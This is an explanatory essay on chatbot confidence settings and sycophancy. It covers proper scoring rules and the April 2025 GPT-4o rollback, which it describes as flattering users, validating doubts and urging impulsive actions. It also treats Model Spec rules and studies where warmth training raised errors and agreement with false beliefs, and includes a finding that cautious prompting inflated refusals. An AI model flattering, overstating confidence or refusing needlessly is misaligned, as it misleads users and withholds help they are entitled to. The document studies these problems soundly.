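Squared error makes the cost of a false claim explicit. Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, and charge the chatbot the squared difference between that outcome and its stated confidence. If the true chance of being right is p and the chatbot states q, the average cost is

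p × (1 − q)² + (1 − p) × q²

For the bridge, where p is 0.7:

- stating 70% costs 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.063 + 0.147 = 0.21
- stating 90% costs 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.007 + 0.243 = 0.25.

The formula can also be written as

p × (1 − p) + (q − p)²

The p × (1 − p) term reflects what the chatbot does not know, and rewording the answer cannot reduce it. The (q − p)² term is the added penalty for misstating the probability, and it is zero only when q equals p. Stating 50% also gives a penalty of 0.25, so in this case too much caution is as bad as overconfidence.

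The difference matters in use. Over 100 answers like this one, a user who hears "90%" will expect 10 mistakes and get 30.

Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if stating the true probability gives the best average score. Squaring the difference between the stated probability and the outcome makes the penalty proper. Without the square, a chatbot with a 70% chance of being right would receive an average penalty of 0.42 for stating 70% and only 0.30 for stating 100%, so it would score best by exaggerating its confidence. A reward model that simply favors confident wording is not proper either, and letting users adjust the strength of that bias would not make it so.

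People differ in how much a mistake would hurt them. Someone playing a trivia game may be happy with a 70% guess, while someone checking the dose of a medicine may not want one at all. Both should see the same 70% confidence estimate, but they can reasonably differ on whether to rely on the answer.

### What a hedging setting could change

A setting could change how the chatbot words its uncertainty, when it mentions it, or how much confidence it conveys. Here is how each might affect the answer about the bridge:

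| What the setting changes | Position | Example answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | Brief | Probably 1931. |
| Wording | Numerical | 1931 (about 70% sure). |
| Wording | Explained | Probably 1931. I am about 70% sure, because I may be confusing it with a bridge nearby. |
| When to mention doubt | Below 90% | Probably 1931. |
| When to mention doubt | Below 50% | 1931. |
| Confidence conveyed | Bold | It was definitely 1931. |
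| Confidence conveyed | Timid | I really can't say, but there is a slim chance it was 1931. |

The wording setting is reasonable to offer because all its positions convey roughly the same odds, although "probably" is less precise than a number. The bold and timid positions both misstate the odds, so a label such as "confident style" would present an error as a preference.

A setting for when to mention doubt needs more care because people assume an answer is confident if it mentions no doubt. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people the openings of a chatbot's answers and asked whether they would rely on the answer or look it up. They relied on plain statements nearly 90% of the time, about as often as on emphatic ones. If the chatbot mentions doubt only when its confidence is below 50%, most users will take "1931" as close to certain. The interface would have to make clear that an answer with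 no stated doubt may have only a 50% chance of being right.

A few overconfident answers can also have a lasting effect. In a related experiment, people played 50 rounds of a trivia game with a chatbot's help. One group saw five confident wrong answers in the first 20 rounds, and another saw five hedged correct ones. In later rounds, when the chatbot's wording matched its accuracy again, the first group made the right decision 86% of the time and the second group 98%. Each group had about 25 people, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the result suggests that overconfidence can do more harm than the symmetrical squared-error rule implies.

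Developers may also find it hard to change only an answer's wording. Hosking and colleagues told several models to "Respond in a cautious, defensive and uncertain way", as if unfamiliar with the topic. Refusals rose from 3.5% to 24% of responses. The researchers found fewer factual errors than usual in the remaining answers, apparently because these were shorter and made fewer claims. Crowdworkers, however, thought there were more errors. The instruction to act unfamiliar with the topic may explain some of the refusals, and a milder prompt might cause fewer. A developer would still have to check that the same questions get the same answers at every level of hedging.

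### Bing Chat's conversation styles

Microsoft's Bing Chat offered a similar setting in 2023, with a choice of Creative, Balanced and Precise styles. When Microsoft announced the styles that February, it described Precise answers as shorter and more focused on search, and Creative answers as longer and more natural, with Balanced in between.

That description covers length, tone and the use of search, but not how sure the chatbot had to be before answering or how it would express doubt. A user might reasonably have expected "Precise" to mean fewer mistakes, but the label didn't specify a level of accuracy that anyone could check. Microsoft dropped the three styles in October 2024, when it redesigned the chatbot, by then called Copilot.

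### Letting users set a threshold

A more precise setting would let users decide how sure the chatbot must be before it answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes building such thresholds into tests. The instructions would tell the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, with these scores:

- a correct answer earns 1 point
- "I don't know" earns 0
- a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t) points.

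With t at 50%, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the 70% guess about the bridge scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average and is worth giving. With t at 90%, a wrong answer loses 9 points and the same guess averages 0.7 − 0.3 × 9 = −2, so "I don't know" is better. The guess has a 70% chance of being right in both cases, and only the decision to give it changes.

Most tests effectively set t to zero. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks the paper examined gave no credit for "I don't know", so a model that always guessed would score at least as well as one that admitted ignorance. A developer who trains for high scores on such tests therefore encourages guessing, even if the reward model is unbiased.

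Some models can already follow a confidence threshold set in the prompt. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave four models 1,000 multiple-choice questions and told them to abstain if their confidence fell below a stated level. GPT-4o's decisions depended on both the stated threshold and its confidence when it had answered the same questions earlier. Given the same prompt, Google's Gemma 3 27B abstained less than 5% of the time until the threshold reached 80%. The researchers then tested 20 paraphrases, 13 of which made Gemma abstain more than 80% of the time when the threshold was 100%. They used the one with the highest abstention rate. Because small changes in wording can have a large effect, a control built on a prompt needs testing on each model.

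They also showed that a developer can change how often a model abstains without changing its threshold. When they amplified or suppressed a pattern linked to confidence inside Gemma, its abstention rate ranged from 7.0% to 66.5%. About two thirds of the effect came from a change in the model's confidence and about a quarter from a change in how it acted on that confidence. A "bolder" setting built this way would make the model answer more often mainly by raising its confidence without adding to its knowledge, and the abstention rate alone would not reveal this.

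Training a model to follow a threshold has proved harder than writing the scoring rule. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He et al., 2026) explains why an earlier attempt produced a model that ignored the user's number. The attempt used GRPO, the training method from the length-penalty experiment, which usually divides each group's rewards by their standard deviation. Suppose a model gives three right answers and one wrong one. The wrong answer earns −1 at a 50% target and −9 at a 90% target. But after GRPO subtracts the average and divides, each right answer gets 0.58 and the wrong one gets −1.73 at either target, so training loses the difference between them.

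He and colleagues left out the division. They also gradually scaled down the rewards at high targets, so the large penalties would not dominate training. The scaling doesn't change which decision is best, because it multiplies the reward for every outcome by the same positive number.

With this method, a small model learned to respond to the target percentage in the prompt. Across eight tests, raising the target from 10% to 90% increased the share of questions the model declined from about 19% to 49%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%.

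The control works in the right direction, but 81% falls short of the 90% the user asked for. Because the target is a number, anyone with a set of questions and answers can detect the shortfall. A developer could also publish the measured accuracy and the share of declined questions beside each position of the control. The evidence comes mainly from questions with checkable answers, so the researchers could reward correctness directly. For open-ended conversation, a developer would probably still need a learned reward model, which may penalize the chatbot for admitting doubt.

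## Flattery in ChatGPT: the 2025 rollback, the written rules and the personality settings

A learned reward can favor flattery as well as confident wording, and in April 2025 this became a problem across ChatGPT. On April 24, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model, and finished the next day. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled anger and urged impulsive actions. By April 27, the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on April 28 it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

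### The extra reward signal

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users like the answers. Their relative weights shape how the model behaves. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, along with fresher data and changes to memory. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they had weakened the primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check".

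A small change in the weights can reverse which answer training favors. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on the thumbs signal, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs signal makes up 30% of the total, the candid answer wins by 0.71 to 0.69. At 40%, the flattering answer wins by 0.72 to 0.68. OpenAI did not publish the actual weights.

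OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post of April 29, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. People usually click thumbs-up or thumbs-down soon after reading an answer, before they have acted on any advice in it. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* criticized OpenAI more broadly for training the system to please customers immediately instead of helping them.

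OpenAI defended the signal as often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. That is a better argument for using thumbs-down than for using thumbs-up, and Lowe's concern was about thumbs-up.

### Why testing did not stop the release

Before the release, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts try the model, and gave it to a small number of users in an A/B test, which compares two versions. The evaluations generally looked good and the users seemed to like the new model, but some of the experts said its behavior "felt" slightly off. No test in the release process measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI released the model because of the positive results, which it later called the wrong decision.

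The A/B test was a weak check on this update because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, which the new reward signal also used. A model trained to get more thumbs-up tends to do well on such a test whether or not its answers have improved. The experts' impressions were less precise but independent of the reward.

### Repairs to the model and settings for users

In the April 29 post, OpenAI promised both to change its training and to give users more control. These two responses affect different people:

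| Date | Measure | What it affects |
|---|---|---|
| April 27, 2025 | Emergency change to the system prompt | Everyone's answers |
| April 28–29, 2025 | Return to the previous version | Everyone's answers |
| Announced April 29 | More weight on long-term satisfaction when using feedback | The training of later models |
| Announced May 2 | Sycophancy tests, and a rule that behavior problems can block a launch | Which models OpenAI releases |
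| August and November 2025 | Preset personalities | Tone, for users who pick a preset |
| December 19, 2025 | Controls for warmth, enthusiasm, emojis, and headers and lists | Tone and formatting, for users who change them |

OpenAI argued for settings on the grounds that users have different tastes. It wrote that with 500 million people using ChatGPT every week, "a single default can't capture every preference". That is true of tone, but differences in taste don't explain what went wrong in April, when a change in the reward made the default worse for people with all sorts of tastes.

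OpenAI's longer account, published on May 2, explains the causes in more detail. The company planned broader evaluations, more weight on hands-on testing, an optional early-testing phase and clearer announcements of changes, but no new user settings. It seems to have thought that it should fix flattery in the model but let users choose the tone.

Flattery would probably have been a popular option, given the A/B test results. But OpenAI has not offered it under that name, either as a preset or as one of the later controls.

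### What users can adjust

The early presets were Cynic, Robot, Listener and Nerd, according to Axios' *OpenAI says ChatGPT is now smarter, warmer* (2025). The GPT-5.1 update of November 12, 2025 brought Friendly, Efficient, Professional, Candid and Quirky. The update also made GPT-5.1 Instant, ChatGPT's most used model, warmer by default. People who had liked GPT-5's cooler manner had to change a setting to get something like it.

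In December, OpenAI added controls called characteristics. As of September 2026, OpenAI's *Characteristics in ChatGPT* lists four: warmth, enthusiasm, headers and lists, and emojis. Users can turn each one up or down from the default, and their choices carry over to new chats. The page lists no control for length, although its introduction mentions brevity, and none for agreement or confidence. Users can still ask for any of these in custom instructions, a text field that ChatGPT applies to every conversation.

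Turning warmth down should "keep the same response length and completeness", according to the page, which includes no similar statement about turning warmth up. The page illustrates both settings with advice on preparing for a job interview. The cooler sample recommends researching the company and confirming logistics, while the warmer one mentions neither. These are short illustrations, not measurements, but they suggest a test of the warmth control should count the useful points in each answer as well as rate the tone.

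The warmer sample also begins with "You've got this", although the chatbot has no information about the person's chances. Most people would take this as a pleasantry, but users can't tell from the label "warm" how often the chatbot will agree with their mistakes. Only experiments can establish whether warmer chatbots do so more often.

The controls are also relative to a default that keeps changing. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record four changes to the default style in early 2026. On January 22 OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational, and on February 10 it made the model's tone more measured. GPT-5.3 Instant, released on March 3, used fewer unnecessary caveats, and an update on March 16 removed some teaser-style phrases. The same high warmth setting would therefore have produced different behavior over this period. Unlike a numerical length penalty, "more warm" has no fixed zero,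 so researchers can compare its effects only within one version of the model.

Users could also change ChatGPT's tone by choosing a different model. OpenAI kept GPT-4o, without the April update, among ChatGPT's older models until February 13, 2026. This was a much cruder control than a warmth setting, because anyone who preferred GPT-4o's tone also had to accept its knowledge, reasoning and mistakes.

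### Levels of authority in the Model Spec

OpenAI sets out how its models should behave in a public document, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025). Each section has a level of authority, which determines who can override it. The October 2025 version has five levels:

| Level | Who or what can override it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Root | No one within a conversation | Rules against helping to cause catastrophic harm |
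| System | OpenAI, through system messages | Rules that vary with the product or the user's age |
| Developer | Developers, by explicit instruction | Default instructions for apps built on the model |
| User | Users or developers, by explicit instruction | "Don't be sycophantic", "Do not lie" |
| Guideline | Explicit instructions or context | "Be warm", "Express uncertainty" |

In OpenAI's example of context, a user asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate. The request doesn't mention swearing, but it implies that the guideline against swearing no longer applies. Context can't override a user-level rule in this way. If someone shares a poem and seems anxious for praise, the model should still follow the rule against sycophancy, because the person hasn't asked it to do otherwise.

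The rule allows a good deal of kindness. In one of OpenAI's examples, a user shares a haiku about eating fast food in a hotel room. The approved answer praises the poem at length but also mentions that it doesn't follow the traditional 5-7-5 syllable pattern. An answer with only praise breaks the rule. In another, a man who has cheated on his girlfriend asks whether she will forgive him. The model may express sympathy and offer to help him think through what to do next, but it may not assure him that she will forgive him.

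OpenAI also promises that customization in ChatGPT "should never override any principles above the “guideline” level". The four characteristics mostly comply, since OpenAI treats warmth, formatting and a professional tone as guidelines in the document. Enthusiasm fits less clearly, because OpenAI instructs the model not to sugar-coat things in a user-level section, "Be rationally optimistic". An enthusiastic ChatGPT should therefore still report bad news accurately.

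OpenAI said the April update raised concerns about emotional over-reliance, which now falls under a stricter rule. The October 2025 version of the Model Spec added a root-level section, "Respect real-world ties", which discourages language that could isolate people or make them emotionally dependent on the model. Users cannot turn this rule off.

### Flattery on request

Under the general rules, a user's explicit instruction can override a user-level section, so someone could override the rule against sycophancy by telling ChatGPT to praise everything they write. Selecting "more warm" from a menu should not have this effect, because of the commitment on customization. OpenAI does not specify whether that commitment also covers what users type into the custom instructions field.

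OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (March 25, 2026) explains why the company requires an explicit instruction. Defaults such as truthfulness should not drift with the mood of a conversation, and if a user wants the model to take a different factual stance, asking openly keeps the change "transparent and legible".

This is a good reason to allow a single request. A person who asks for only encouragement before a performance knows why the answer is positive. The reason is less convincing for a saved instruction, which might still apply months later when the same person asks whether to sign a contract. A reminder that the instruction is active would help, as would an easy way to suspend it for one question.

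### Where uncertainty and length fall

"Express uncertainty" is a guideline, so it has weaker protection than the rule against sycophancy. Two user-level sections still limit any control over how certain ChatGPT sounds. Under "Do not lie", the model should be forthright about its confidence, and under "Avoid factual, reasoning, and formatting errors", it should hedge appropriately, look for more information or explain that it cannot give a confident answer. A control could reasonably make expressions of doubt shorter or more conversational, but making ChatGPT sound more certain than it should would break these rules.

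The guideline on uncertainty also ranks possible answers in the order that Fein and colleagues expected of a good reward model, but adds "no answer" between hedged right answers and hedged wrong ones. The reward models they tested did not follow that order, so a developer can put it in a written guideline and still train with a reward that contradicts it.

OpenAI also tells the model to express its uncertainty in words unless a user or developer asks for numbers. Words are harder to check than percentages.

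Length falls mainly under the guideline "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". It lists reasons for longer answers, such as informative detail, and for shorter ones, such as the time redundant text wastes. It also discourages excessive hedging, disclaimers and apologies. A user-level section, "Have conversational sense", calls for longer answers to complicated or sensitive questions and shorter answers to simple ones. Users can therefore freely choose answer length, but the principle of fitting length to the question has stronger protection.

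It is odd that the characteristics don't include a control for length. The written rules would allow one, and differing preferences about length are at least as legitimate as those about emojis. The reason may be practical, since a length that suits one question can be wrong for the next.

### Changes between versions

The rule against sycophancy predates the April 2025 failure. The February 2025 version of the Model Spec, which the blogger Zvi reviewed in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, already had that rule at user level and the rule on uncertainty at guideline level. Both were at the same levels in the October version, although OpenAI had reorganized the higher levels in September. A copy of the December 2025 version on the developer site CSDN keeps the five levels and the commitment on customization.

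The newest version is from August 18, 2026. In its notes on the update, OpenAI lists clearer principles for relationships with teenagers, guidance on false or unsupported premises, and a new section on being clear about capabilities and limits. It also removed outdated guidance for models that cannot reason before they answer. OpenAI does not mention any change to the levels for sycophancy, uncertainty or length in the notes.

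### Could OpenAI relabel a fault as a choice?

One view is that written levels prevent this kind of relabeling. OpenAI could not easily present the April behavior as a matter of personality because it had already classed sycophancy as something the model should avoid unless explicitly asked. The record fits this view fairly well. OpenAI withdrew the update, said its own rules discouraged the behavior, and left the rule at the same level afterward. Its later controls cover features it had already treated mostly as guidelines.

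However, the levels did not stop the failure. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' rules, cites the April update as an example of the gap between rules and behavior. The written rule gave people a standard for calling the behavior a fault, but someone still had to test for it.

OpenAI's March 2026 account supports a more skeptical view. The company writes that when training teaches a model something inconsistent with the Model Spec, it treats this as a serious bug and works "either to adjust behavior or the Model Spec". Read literally, this allows OpenAI to resolve a mismatch by changing the rule. OpenAI also says that the Model Spec is partly descriptive and that it usually aims no more than three months ahead of what its models do.

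Allowing such changes makes sense because the rule itself is sometimes wrong. For example, OpenAI used to advise models to show their work before answering difficult problems. It says that newer models learn to do this in training, so the advice had become unnecessary. If OpenAI could never revise the document, it would have to train models to follow obsolete rules.

Zvi is still right to object that whoever controls the top level can change the other rules, and in practice that is OpenAI. It can move sycophancy from user level to guideline level without approval from any outside body.

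But such a move would be easy to spot, because OpenAI publishes each version and anyone can compare them. A change in the examples would be harder to notice. OpenAI could permit more flattery without changing the name or level of the rule against sycophancy if a future version approved the answer that only praises the haiku. It could also make the default warmer without editing the document, as it did with GPT-5.1. Readers would then have to examine the model's behavior to judge whether the added warmth amounts to flattery.

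So far, there is good evidence that OpenAI still treats flattery as a fault and little evidence that it has relabeled it. The levels usefully make one kind of relabeling visible, but they do not prevent it.

### Measuring whether models follow the rules

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering 225 specific points in the Model Spec. GPT-5 Thinking graded each answer five times from 1 to 7 using a short rubric, and a median of 6 or 7 counted as compliant. GPT-4o complied on 72% of prompts, GPT-5 Instant on 82% and GPT-5 Thinking on 89%. Two later models scored 84% and 87%.

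These results suggest that newer models follow the document more closely overall, although GPT-4o was judged by rules that OpenAI wrote after training it. They provide little evidence about sycophancy in particular, because with fewer than three prompts per point on average, a score for any single rule would be very uncertain. Guo and Wolfe describe their test as a low-resolution view. They report no results with a preset or characteristic switched on.

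The same approach could test the commitment on customization. A researcher would write a few hundred prompts in which users make mistakes, ask for criticism or seek approval for a bad plan, then run each prompt at low, default and high warmth. If the commitment holds, the tone should change while corrections and criticisms stay equally frequent. The grader should not be an OpenAI model.

### What users of Claude can change

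Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, also separates adjustable defaults from firmer commitments, but it gives honesty a stronger position. Operators (businesses that build products on Claude) can adjust many defaults within Anthropic's limits, and users can adjust some within the operators' limits. Users can ask for crude language or blunt, harsh feedback. They can also ask Claude to stop suggesting professional help when discussing personal struggles, as long as there are no signs of risk.

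The constitution tells Claude not to flatter people or tell even white lies. It describes honesty as almost, but not quite, an absolute constraint. These standards apply only to sincere statements, so Claude can still play a role or write a one-sided essay on request.

OpenAI, by contrast, treats both "Do not lie" and "Don't be sycophantic" as defaults that an explicit instruction can override. The practical difference may be small, since few people ask a chatbot to deceive them. It matters most for someone who sincerely asks for constant approval. The model may comply under OpenAI's rules, while under Anthropic's it should look for something kind to say that is also true. Neither document is evidence of what the models actually do.

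### Arguments for and against the settings

When GPT-5.1 came out, Simo, who headed OpenAI's applications business, made the company's case for the presets in *Moving beyond one-size-fits-all*. Simo asked readers to imagine that human assistants could behave in only one way, and argued that one default "clearly can't meet everyone's needs". OpenAI also says in the Model Spec that it prefers to put as many instructions as possible at guideline level, to avoid being paternalistic.

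Users who find ChatGPT gushing can also turn down its warmth and enthusiasm, or choose the Candid or Efficient personality. If people who like a warm manner can select it, OpenAI has less reason to impose it on everyone else.

Much of the published criticism after April 2025 concerned the training, but it has implications for the settings too. A menu doesn't help people who never open it, so it cannot make up for a flattering default. OpenAI's Joanne Jang had already said in a February 2025 Verge article, mirrored by TechYes, that users should not have to engineer their prompts to avoid mere agreement, which implies that ChatGPT should be candid by default.

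Another objection is that the available controls do not match the complaint. A user who is tired of hearing that every idea is brilliant will probably choose "less warm", but OpenAI describes that option as a more emotionally neutral tone, not as more criticism. The chatbot could still approve of a bad plan, and the neutral tone may make the flattery harder to recognize.

This last objection supports better labels and testing more than it supports removing the controls. OpenAI could state beside the warmth setting that warmth does not affect how often ChatGPT disagrees, if measurements confirm this. If disagreement fell as warmth rose, users would need to know that before choosing.

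## Training models to be warmer: effects on accuracy and agreement

OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that its style controls, including the one for warmth, let them "keep the same capabilities, but adjust the vibe". This assumes that changing the tone doesn't change the substance of the answers. When OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer for everyone in August 2025, it said internal tests showed "no rise in sycophancy", according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI just made GPT-5 'warmer and friendlier' with a big personality update*. The quoted announcement gives no figures.

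Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher at the University of Oxford trained five chatbots to sound warmer and found that all five made more mistakes (*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Nature, April 2026).

### How the researchers made the chatbots warmer

The five models were Llama 8B and Llama 70B from Meta, Mistral Small, Qwen 32B from Alibaba, and GPT-4o. The researchers took 1,617 ChatGPT conversations that users had shared, containing 3,667 answers, and asked GPT-4o to rewrite every answer in a warmer style while preserving its meaning and factual accuracy. They compared 50 of the rewritten answers with the originals, then fine-tuned each model to imitate the warm versions.

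The researchers measured warmth with GPT-2, a small, old language model, by comparing how probable a text is after phrases such as "My friend said" and after phrases such as "The stranger said". Scores rose sharply during the first two passes through the training data and then leveled off, so they tested the chatbots after two passes. Human raters also found these versions warmer than the originals.

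### Errors, false beliefs and sadness

The test questions came from four public sets with checkable answers: TriviaQA (general knowledge), TruthfulQA (common misconceptions), MedQA (medicine) and a set of 125 prompts about conspiracy theories and other disinformation. The chatbots answered in free text, and GPT-4o graded the answers.

Warm versions gave wrong answers 8.6 percentage points more often on MedQA, 8.4 on TruthfulQA, 5.4 on disinformation and 4.9 on TriviaQA. The average increase was 7.43 points, or about one extra mistake in every 13 questions. The range of 10 to 30 points in the paper's abstract is well above these averages, so it must describe particular models, tasks or conditions.

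*Friendly AI chatbots make more mistakes*, from the University of Oxford, gives an example in which two models were asked whether Hitler escaped to Argentina in 1945. The original model answered that he had killed himself in Berlin. The warmer model replied that many people believe he escaped, and mentioned declassified American documents that supposedly support the idea.

The researchers then added a sentence to each question, such as a statement of how the user felt or a wrong guess at the answer.

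| Added to the question | Extra errors by the warm version (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 7.4 |
| High or low stakes | 7.4 |
| A relationship with the chatbot | 6.6 |
| Admiration for the chatbot, or deference to it | 5.2 |
| Any emotion | 8.9 |
| Sadness | 11.9 |
| A false belief | 11.0 |
| A false belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

The figures for false beliefs come from a separate regression, in which the gap on questions with no belief or emotion was 6.8 points. A false belief therefore widened the gap by about four points. The other seven or so points reflect errors the warm versions would probably have made without the false belief.

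Part of those four points may also come from a higher starting error rate. False beliefs made the original models err more often too, and the same proportional effect looks larger when the starting rate is higher. In the main regression, warmth multiplied the odds of an error by about 1.53. That would raise a 20% error rate by 7.7 points, to 27.7%, and a 40% error rate by 10.5 points, to 50.5%. Users with false beliefs still get more wrong answers from the warmer models, but this possibility makes the result weaker evidence that warmth makes models especially likely to agree with users.

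### What the controls rule out

Fine-tuning can damage a chatbot in ways unrelated to tone, so the researchers looked for other explanations. On two standard benchmarks, MMLU and a set of school mathematics problems, the warm versions did about as well as the originals, except for Llama 8B, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. Warm and original versions also refused harmful requests at similar rates. These results make a general loss of ability or of safety training unlikely for the four larger models. They also suggest that a developer who relied on standard benchmarks would have missed the problem.

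Length explains very little of the effect of warmth. The warm answers were shorter, at 734 characters on average compared with 877, and shorter answers tended to contain more errors, but adjusting for length only reduced the effect from 7.43 points to 6.99.

In the most important control, the researchers had the same answers rewritten in a cold style (direct, concise and emotionally neutral) and fine-tuned Qwen 32B, Llama 70B and GPT-4o on them. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points higher than the original models' to 13 points lower. They made fewer errors than the warm models throughout, and the difference was statistically significant in 79% of the conditions. So neither fine-tuning on these conversations nor changing the style causes the errors by itself. The control doesn't fully isolate warmth, because the cold answers were also more direct, and directness might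 protect accuracy.

Finally, the researchers used the system prompt to ask the same three models to be warm, without any training. Accuracy often fell, though less sharply and less consistently than after fine-tuning. When users stated false beliefs, it fell by up to 14 points for Qwen 32B and 12 for Llama 70B. Damage from fine-tuning therefore can't fully explain the loss of accuracy. A company that builds its warmth setting as a hidden instruction should test it as carefully as one that trains the setting into the model.

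### Was it the warmth or the training data?

Shi, Mehreen and colleagues argue in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) that the Oxford study lacked a crucial comparison with a model trained on the same conversations in their original tone. They built a larger set of 15,870 conversations from the same source and fine-tuned three models of about 8 billion parameters, once on the original answers and once on warm rewrites. The table shows averages across the three models, calculated from the paper's results.

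| Test | Before training | Trained on original answers | Trained on warm answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA (% correct) | 76 | 69 | 71 |
| TriviaQA (% correct) | 56 | 49 | 50 |
| MedQA (% correct) | 64 | 59 | 59 |
| Honesty under pressure (%) | 50 | 46 | 55 |
| Empathy (1 to 5) | 3.7 | 3.2 | 4.3 |

The honesty test checks whether a model contradicts its own stated beliefs when a user asks it for disinformation. Training on the original answers lowered accuracy about as much as training on the warm ones, on every measure. Shi and colleagues conclude that most of the loss comes from a mismatch between long, casual conversations and short factual tests.

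This is a serious objection, but it doesn't explain why cold training on the Oxford conversations did so little harm. The difference may be due to the set-up. Shi and colleagues used almost ten times as many conversations, twice the learning rate and mostly smaller models, so the data itself could have done more damage and masked a modest effect of tone. Their original answers also came from a 2023 or earlier version of ChatGPT, and imitating an old chatbot may make a newer one worse.

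Their tests also differed from the Oxford study's. They used multiple-choice versions of TruthfulQA and MedQA, and they didn't add false beliefs to factual questions, a condition in which the Oxford study found some of its largest gaps. Their sycophancy test asked for opinions on philosophy, politics and language research. The three models already sided with the user about 94% to 96% of the time before any training, so the test had almost no room to show an increase.

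The reply is good evidence that ordinary fine-tuning can cause losses of this size in small models, but much weaker evidence that warmth is harmless. A better experiment would use one model to rewrite the same answers in warm, neutral and cold styles, train models on each version, and test them on free-form questions with and without false beliefs.

### What the Oxford study leaves open

Ibrahim and colleagues did not test ChatGPT's warmth control or its preset personalities. They fine-tuned GPT-4o through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and all five models they studied date from 2024. OpenAI may train its controls with more sophisticated methods, and newer models may respond differently. The researchers also note that their tests could overstate the risk if people seldom disclose something personal when they ask a factual question.

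The definition of warmth used in training matters too. The style included validating language, and the model was instructed to write like the user's closest and most supportive friend. The models may have partly learned to validate users, which is already close to agreeing with them. A milder style that acknowledges feelings without endorsing claims might do less harm.

The study also does not show that the trade-off is unavoidable, because the researchers trained only for warmth. They suggest that developers could reward warmth and accuracy together, or train on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as the responses of skilled therapists.

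### Attempts to separate warmth from agreement

Shi and colleagues tried something similar with 4,803 examples chosen to resemble the tests more closely. In one version every answer was warm, while in the other the tone varied with the situation: direct for mathematics, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medicine and warm for emotional support.

With these examples, even uniform warmth lowered factual accuracy scores on TruthfulQA, TriviaQA and MedQA by at most three points in any of the three models. Honesty under pressure fell more, by 23 points in Llama, 9 in Qwen and 13 in DeepSeek. For all three models, the version with varied tone scored higher on honesty than the uniformly warm one, by 7 to 29 points. That advantage may come from the examples of firm correction as much as from the reduced warmth. The experiment also lacked a neutral version of the training set, the same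 gap that Shi and colleagues criticized in the Oxford study.

Another experiment used reinforcement learning to train one model with a reward for empathy. The model's empathy score rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while its TriviaQA accuracy and honesty each fell by about six points. This was a single run, but it is the paper's closest match to how a learned reward might shape a commercial chatbot.

Results for newer models are more encouraging. *FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) had a simulated user pressure eight current chatbots over ten-turn conversations. An AI judge scored sycophancy separately from validation, which meant acknowledging what the user had shared, describing it accurately and respecting the user's choices. A chatbot could therefore fail by being too agreeable or too cold. The study compared an ordinary system prompt with one that put accuracy first and, for four of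 the models, with a third that asked for both accuracy and proportionate warmth.

| Prompt | Gemini 3.8 Flash: sycophancy failures | Gemini 3.8 Flash: validation failures | GPT-6 Astra: sycophancy failures | GPT-6 Astra: validation failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.4% | 5.5% | 27.4% | 0.9% |
| Accuracy first | 7.4% | 41.8% | 3.1% | 15.5% |
| Accuracy and warmth | 24.9% | 0.9% | 8.2% | at most 0.9% |

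The balanced prompt removed more than half of these two models' sycophancy failures without making them colder. The researchers tuned it by hand against the same rules the judge used, so it may work less well elsewhere. The result still shows that current models can be considerably less agreeable with no measured loss of warmth. The accuracy-first prompt shows the risk of judging a setting by sycophancy alone, because it looks like the best of the three on that measure.

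Targeted training can reduce agreement as well. Anthropic reports that after it added training data on relationship advice, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on that topic and improved in other areas too. That rate doesn't measure whether the advice became colder. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (Cheung and Yang, 2026) trained models on warm replies to disagreeable users. The models stayed warm and became better at refusing harmful requests.

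In *Too Nice to Tell the Truth*, Shah, Mishra and Silpasuwanchai (2026) tested 13 small models with 275 personas written into the prompt. In nine of the models, more agreeable personas were more sycophantic, with correlations as high as 0.87. Yet most personas were less sycophantic than the same model with no persona. On a sycophancy scale from 0 to 1, Llama 3.1 8B averaged 0.05 with a persona and 0.36 without. A warm setting could therefore be more sycophantic than a cool one but less sycophantic than the default, which is a good reason to publish figures for all three.

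### Adjusting a trait inside the model

Another approach, steering, strengthens or weakens a pattern in the model's internal activity, as Kumaran and colleagues did with Gemma's confidence. For sycophancy, the pattern distinguishes giving in from holding firm. *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads* (2026) reports that steering one type of component lowered two sycophancy rates to 34.4% and 25.0%, compared with 45.1% and 42.7% for random changes to the same components. Accuracy after a user's challenge stayed high, but these figures don't measure warmth.

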